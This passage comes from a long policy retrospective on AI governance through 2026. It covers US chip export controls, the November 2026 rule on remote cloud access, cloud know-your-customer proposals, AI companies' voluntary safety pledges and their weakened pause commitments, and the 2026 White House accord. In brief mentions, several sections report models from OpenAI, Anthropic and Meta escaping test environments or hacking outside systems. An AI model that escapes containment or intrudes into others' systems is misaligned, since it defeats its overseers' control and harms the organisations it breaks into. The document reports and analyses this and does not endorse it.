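Allen's forecast was also partly right, though his record is almost the reverse of theirs. He correctly predicted that the gap in chips would grow, that China would struggle most with manufacturing, and that smuggling and weak enforcement would undermine the policy. He was wrong about SMIC. The administration was trying to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometre production, but within a year the company was making 7-nanometre chips in volume. "You can't come" did not hold either. By late 2026 China was six to nine months behind and was offering its best models as free downloads.

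### Slower, and safer?

Export controls have clearly left Chinese developers with far less compute than they would like, but it is less certain whether the controls slowed Chinese AI. Compute shortages surely delayed Chinese developers somewhat, but so did a shortage of money, and Chan blames both. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on equipment and data centres in 2025 alone. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals, so a lag of six to nine months is roughly an upper limit on the delay the controls had caused by 2026. The same compute shortage could slow China more if copying becomes harder.

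There is no sign that the controls slowed AI development in the world as a whole. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill for much of this period, so many of the chips it could not sell in China went to other buyers. The controls probably slowed China by a matter of months, which would make a 2022 prediction that no government could slow AI anywhere wrong. The controls don't disprove the narrower prediction that no government could slow the frontier, because they never aimed to do that. Their official purpose, which Patel and colleagues quote, was to hinder China's military, its weapons design and its surveillance.

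The claim that the controls made AI safer has not been tested. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that tighter controls could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help efforts to talk to Chinese experts about AI safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from tighter controls even if the argument were wrong. The argument is still reasonable, because a leader only three months ahead may not dare to slow down, whereas a longer lead would let it do so without being overtaken. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if the leaders use the time for safety, and they could as easily use it to build faster.

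One drawback of the controls is that each year they give Chinese companies more reason to end the dependence on foreign chips that makes the controls effective. A future agreement on AI might need that dependence because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, verification is easier when few countries can make advanced chips. If Epoch's projections are right, the dependence will last until at least 2030.

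## Were cloud providers made to identify their customers?

Cloud providers did not have to identify their customers for most of the period. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, because American export rules did not prohibit the owners from renting them out. Two presidents ordered identity checks on cloud customers, one in 2021 and the other in 2023, but the first broad rule on renting took effect only on 19 November 2026. It covers only large customers with a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

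### Why a company could rent what it could not buy

A customer in Beijing can send code and data to a server in Malaysia, run the work on chips there, and download the result. Export law mostly covers things that move, and the chips stay in Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, decided in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

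The gap remained as the rules on chip sales got stricter. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that selling advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had required a licence since November 2023. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says that Chinese companies dominate South-East Asia's rental market.

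### What a KYC rule asks of a provider

A know-your-customer rule for cloud companies would work roughly like the checks that banks run on new accounts:

1. The provider identifies each customer, including who owns the company and who is paying, and checks the answers.
2. It keeps records of these checks and of what the customer rented.
3. It reports certain customers to the government, above all those renting enough compute for a large training run.
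4. It refuses or cuts off customers that the government has barred.

The third step is easier than it sounds, because providers bill by the chip and the hour, so they could notice a large training run without reading the customer's data. A run of 10^26 operations would take 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 12,800 of Nvidia's newer B300s over the same period. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the B300s would cost about $200 million.

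Finding out who is behind a customer is harder. The Business Times also mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. A provider that checked only the name on the contract would have identified Speedmatrix but not Alibaba.

In October 2023, Egan and Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud providers should have to identify their customers. They proposed a compute threshold that would change over time, so that the scheme covered developers of frontier models and had little effect on other customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff who could design the scheme with the industry and enforce it, and other countries would need to adopt similar schemes.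 They argued that this would be more precise and flexible than existing controls on frontier development, though they didn't expect it to address every risk from AI.

### The proposal of January 2024

The American plan for customer checks began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order was mainly about foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the department took three years. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had added a second duty, to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

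The proposal came out on 29 January 2024 and combined the two. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer, keep the records for two years after an account closed, and certify each year that they were doing so. They would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have ordered them to restrict or close accounts.

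Public comments were due by 29 April 2024. Objectors in the cloud industry and elsewhere made two main predictions. The first was that the checks would be unworkable, because people open cloud accounts in minutes, often through a reseller, and a small provider has no staff to verify foreign documents. The second was that the checks would drive customers abroad, because a foreign provider could offer a similar server without checking who the customer was.

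Both objections are much stronger against the department's proposal than against Egan and Heim's. The proposal would have applied the same identity check to a student in Brazil renting a five-dollar server and to a company renting thousands of chips. The student could easily go elsewhere, and checking millions of such people would cost a lot and reveal almost nothing about frontier AI. A threshold removes nearly all of that burden. But the department was also trying to carry out the hacking order with the same checks, and a threshold would not have worked for that because hackers need only small servers.

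### From proposal to rule

The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in place, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

Congress also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote use of American chips. The House of Representatives passed it in September 2024, but the Senate let it lapse. The House passed a new version by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had apparently not passed it by the time the department acted in November. That month, lawmakers were pushing to put several export-control measures into the annual defence bill, Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*.

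BIS meanwhile issued narrower measures. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. A KYC requirement followed when the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China. The conditions on those sales took effect on 15 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are located in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent company is. Chinese buyers of H200s therefore had to agree to check their cloud customers for the US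 government, but a data centre in Singapore renting to the same customers did not.

On 31 August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that Washington was still considering limits on renting these chips. BIS released the rule in mid-November.

### Whom the November rule binds

The rule restricts chip exports rather than cloud services. A supplier needs a licence to export an advanced American chip, or to pass it on abroad, if the supplier knows that a data centre will use it to provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company that is based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. In export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is very probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access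 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. The rule does not ban these exports outright, because officials decide licence applications case by case.

The duty continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change, even if it took no part in the original export.

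"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would take four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. Garcia Herrero is right that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

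If the threshold stays fixed, better methods will make it less strict. A capability that requires 32,000 chips today will require only 760 in about two years by the fastest estimate, or in a little over five years by the slowest.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to check customers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Suppliers of advanced American chips and the overseas data centres that use them |
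| Which customers it concerns | All foreign customers | Companies with a base or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Size at which it applies | Any account, with reports only on large training runs | About 760 H100s |
| Reports on training runs | Yes | Apparently not |
| Consequence for the customer | None, unless the government orders one | No access above the threshold without a licence |
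| Status | Never finished | In force since 19 November 2026 |

A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers file reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

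The rule leaves out a good deal:

- Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.
- Customers below the threshold are free to rent. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to work as one, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished one.
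- Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside the rule, because chips that never leave the country are not exported. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent in Virginia what it now needs a licence to rent in Johor. The 2024 proposal would have covered exactly this case.
- Developers from other countries, including the American companies at the frontier, face no new duty to tell anyone what they are training.

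The rule therefore helps Washington slow Chinese developers, but it does little to help outsiders see large training runs in general, which was half of what Egan and Heim wanted.

### The first weeks

The Business Times reported on 26 November, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. People close to a company may exaggerate the harm from a rule that is still open for comment. Losing all overseas compute is also the worst case, since licences remain possible.

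Even in that worst case, the effect on China's lag may be moderate. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. If each new model still came as close to the frontier as it does now, the average lag would grow by about three months. It would probably grow by more, because a developer with fewer chips would also build weaker models.

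The same report shows why the rule's effect will be hard to isolate. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. One of the unnamed sources said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times the size. A chip shortage slows developers down, but it also pushes them to find methods that need fewer chips.

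Data-centre owners reacted quickly. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of a price-index company saying that Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity into the United States. If they succeed, the chips will go to different users, as did many that Nvidia could not sell in China. Malaysia advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on American blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

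It is too early to say whether the rule works. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January. Nobody outside the government yet knows how many licences officials will grant or how well they can trace a customer through several layers of companies. The rule might also face a legal challenge. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable".

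### Were the objectors right?

The 2024 proposal never took effect, so the objectors' prediction that customer checks would be unworkable has not been tested in the form they meant. For large customers, though, the prediction looks wrong. The threshold in the November rule corresponds to 200 to 300 B300s, depending on how the chip is rated, and renting that many costs at least $1 million a month. Few companies rent on that scale, and a provider usually knows a lot about a customer who owes it that much. Some customers can still evade the checks by disguising who owns them, which is a serious problem but doesn't make the checks unworkable.

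The prediction that customers would go abroad is also untested, and the November rule mostly avoids the problem. A rule on American cloud companies gives customers a reason to switch to foreign ones. A rule on American chips still applies when a foreign company's data centre uses them, so customers can escape it only by finding chips that don't depend on American technology. Huawei is the obvious supplier, but it cannot meet demand even in China. Egan and Heim proposed getting other countries to adopt the same checks. The US government has instead threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and Malaysia's advice to its data centres suggests that this pressure has some effect.

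The delay seems to have been mostly political. The Commerce Department missed its first deadline by two and a half years, and a change of president then helped stop the proposal. The House twice passed a bill that did not become law. Some of the difficulty was legal, because Congress had not clearly overruled the 2009 and 2014 opinions that stood in the way. But the department eventually wrote the rule as an amendment to its existing export regulations, which suggests it could have tried this years earlier.

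The rule's timing also suggests that it was a response to political pressure. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that finalizing the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Huang had lost his job as head of Nvidia over the scandal the week before, though he later got it back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have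 never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

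## Did AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Between 2023 and 2026, while governments were slow to pass binding rules, the leading AI developers signed three sets of public safety commitments, and most also wrote their own safety frameworks. They have mostly kept the easier promises, such as publishing reports about their models. The most important promise for controlling development was to pause if safeguards weren't ready, and by mid-2026 four of the leading companies had weakened or dropped it.

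### Two forecasts about self-governance

The best-known warning came from Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Both had sat on OpenAI's non-profit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. On 26 May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments should regulate AI companies.

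Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, rejected their account in the same magazine a few days later. They cited a law firm's review, which had found that worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Toner and McCauley were also generalising from one company and from a dispute they had lost. But anyone can compare their forecast with what happened to other promises, whoever was right about that dispute.

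The claim is that companies don't reliably keep their promises, so a single kept or broken promise doesn't settle it. Promises that are easy to keep are weak evidence, since a company might have done the same thing without promising. The best evidence comes from promises that a company could keep only by losing a lot of money or its place among the leaders.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a set level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies that would become industry standards or shape new laws. It had also hoped that governments would see the danger and help by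 the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, break the promises down into parts that a reader can look for. Some are much easier to check than others:

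| Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders | Partly, from published results and from the outside testers |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Rarely, because the information is usually confidential |
| Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft | Hardly, because publishing the details could help thieves |
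| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes, because a reward scheme has to be public |
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | Yes, by examining the output |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their risks | Yes |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | Not really, because almost any research would count |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | Not really, for the same reason |

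The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so the promises might not apply to the next model from a company well behind the leaders. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies meant to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but this did not cancel the promises.

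On 21 May 2024, five days before Toner and McCauley's article, 16 companies signed a second set of commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

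That last promise went further than the 2023 list, which contained no promise to stop. It was also much harder to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework by a given date, but each company sets its own thresholds, and usually only the company knows how close its newest model is to them.

### What the audits found

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text the companies had signed. They then searched all 16 companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each indicator was satisfied. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording.

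OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Apple scored lowest, with four, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits its company scores.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this item, including Meta and Nvidia. They also scored poorly on rewarding people who report flaws, averaging 34%, which is harder to excuse because a secret reward scheme would be pointless. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government.

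Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made sound and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Every company passed the item on joining a forum for sharing information because all belonged to the same government consortium.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have acted on its promise. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies never agreed to show their work, and good security teams are often secretive. The study also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies be required to report, perhaps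 six months after signing, what they did about each promise and whether those actions were new.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in winter 2025, four got lower grades, three got the same grade, and only Meta improved.

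These grades measure how safe the reviewers think each company's practices are, which is different from whether it kept its word, and the Seoul commitments are only one of 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who worry a great deal about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight developers. Reviewers who think the dangers are exaggerated would probably have graded more generously.

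The index's factual findings are more useful here than its grades because reviewers with a different outlook could still confirm the facts. Z.ai, for example, had published no safety framework by June 2026, 16 months after the Seoul deadline. The institute also recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Still, most leading companies did what they had promised in Seoul. METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, though xAI's framework was still marked as a draft.

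A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that doesn't require it to do anything. The institute found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers thought xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. They also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers.

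### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI made a much more specific promise than any on the White House list. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work.

The phrase "to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, and OpenAI's compute was growing fast. If, hypothetically, it tripled every year, the promised amount would equal less than 7% of the company's compute after one year and about 2% after two. Someone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute would have expected far more than it committed to. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the amount over the four years.

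The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the 20%.

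In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original promise was similar, but the compute was for one difficult research problem. "Safety efforts" could include stopping ChatGPT from giving bad medical advice, which OpenAI has to work on anyway to sell the product.

The evidence that OpenAI broke the original promise is fairly good, but it comes from a departing employee and unnamed people, and OpenAI has never published figures that could settle the question. Such a promise would be easy to check if companies published how they divide their compute, as Dean and Larsen propose.

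### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under the new version, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

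A reasonable argument for the clause is that one careful company's safeguards don't protect many people if a model that helps people make weapons is already available without safeguards. But the clause ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of the least careful developer at the frontier. If three companies have such clauses and a fourth has almost no safeguards, each of the three may relax its own safeguards as long as they stay a little stronger than the fourth's. The conditions should slow this process, and the duty to announce any change means that outsiders would at least know about it.

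Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its commitment to pause. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the ambitious safeguards are now in the second group.

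Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before they finished.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in federal policy.
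- Some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which concluded that this is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

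Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the point at which the policy would have required it to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the commitments were more binding. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken them, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

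Anthropic was entitled to make the change under the policy's wording. But the pause was valuable only if it would hold when it became inconvenient. If a company can rewrite a pause whenever its rivals don't join in, it has promised to pause only if they do. Anthropic kept changing the policy, and by 8 July 2026 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

Anthropic did keep one costly part of the old policy. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable. Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review them with few or no redactions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples. Outsiders can now see more of what Anthropic is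 doing, but they have less assurance that it would stop.

### Which forecast did better?

Toner and McCauley's prediction has held up. Companies kept the promises that were easy to keep, but mostly not the ones that would have held them back. According to the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger threshold, and some of them cite their competitors as the reason. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks tolerable. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

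In at least one case, a company has kept to a limit at great expense. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use its models without restrictions, and lost the contract. That limit concerned how customers use AI, not how fast Anthropic builds it. Toner and McCauley allowed for such exceptions by writing "reliably". Profit may also not be the only reason companies loosen their promises. A non-profit laboratory that feared being overtaken by a careless rival would be similarly tempted, though it might have less trouble resisting its investors.

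Anthropic hoped that good practice would spread, and it partly did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice then required large developers to publish such frameworks, so a voluntary idea became law in under three years. Anthropic rightly counts this as a success, but only the practice of writing down thresholds and safeguards spread. The promise to stop didn't become standard, and excuses for relaxing it spread among the same companies.

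The companies' leaders have since moved closer to Toner and McCauley's position. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulators' help. This view is convenient for them because it shifts responsibility away from their companies, but Toner and McCauley had made the same argument for government intervention.

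### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government's next step was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 promises, came to the meeting but did not sign the accord.

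New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that the text is under 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, each of which checks the ones before it:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
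2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the text mentions no penalty for a company that ignores it, and that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the text as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called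 the accord "a start".

At first the accord had no dates either. In October the federal task force that oversees it began work and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to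 ‘monitor model safety’*.

Compared with the earlier promises, the accord is stronger on checking and weaker on openness:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Outside checks | Outsiders help test models | Encouraged | An auditor for the company's controls |
| Role for the board | None | None | An independent committee |
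| Public reports | Yes | Yes, a safety framework | Apparently not required |
| Promise to stop if safeguards fall short | No | Yes | No |
| Deadlines | None | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The accord's main addition is an outside auditor who checks whether the company's own controls work, whereas the 2023 promises only had outsiders look for flaws in a model. This is a better check because a model can pass its tests and still escape from a badly secured test environment, as several did in 2026. It also applies during training, before the public can see the model. The accord also adds a board committee, whose role on paper resembles that of OpenAI's old board. The events of November 2023 are a reason to doubt that independent directors can overrule a popular chief executive when a lot of money is at stake.

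The accord leaves out several of the 2023 promises, including those on protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws and publishing reports. The companies have not withdrawn those promises, so in principle both sets apply. The accord also does nothing to slow development. Companies made separate pledges about that in 2026.

How much the accord changes depends on the company. Anthropic already had METR's staff working inside it, so hiring an auditor may change little there. Anthropic's arrangement fell short on what auditors may publish, and the accord doesn't settle that. SpaceX has much more to do. xAI did not sign the 2023 promises, and in June the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The accord's first deadline is 31 December, so none of its promises has been tested yet.

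## Was the 2023 call for a pause bound to fail?

In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and executives asked for an immediate pause. No leading developer paused, and no government forced one to. A year later in Seoul, companies promised to stop if their safeguards fell short, but they kept the right to decide when that had happened. Failure was by far the most likely outcome of the 2023 call, but it is weak evidence that a pause was impossible, because nobody with the power to impose one tried.

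### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute called for the pause in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and made public a week later. Pringle (2023) reports in *It won’t solve the challenges* that the first signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,100 others. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as his research institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The total number of signatures has since passed 31,000.

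The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted every important developer to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, developers and independent experts would write common safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance.

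The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, published on 31 March 2023, said that work on smaller models could continue and that companies could go on selling existing products. Since nobody can test a model before training it, the institute suggested using training compute to decide which runs were too big. That would have been hard to apply, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. The institute believed that companies would like a pause but felt pressure from rivals, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure for all of them. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where scientists agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms after halting some of the experiments.

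The six-month limit did not fit well with the rest of the letter. The signatories wanted rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and the organisers admitted that their wider reforms would take longer than six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed because he thought the letter asked for too little.

### What the critics predicted

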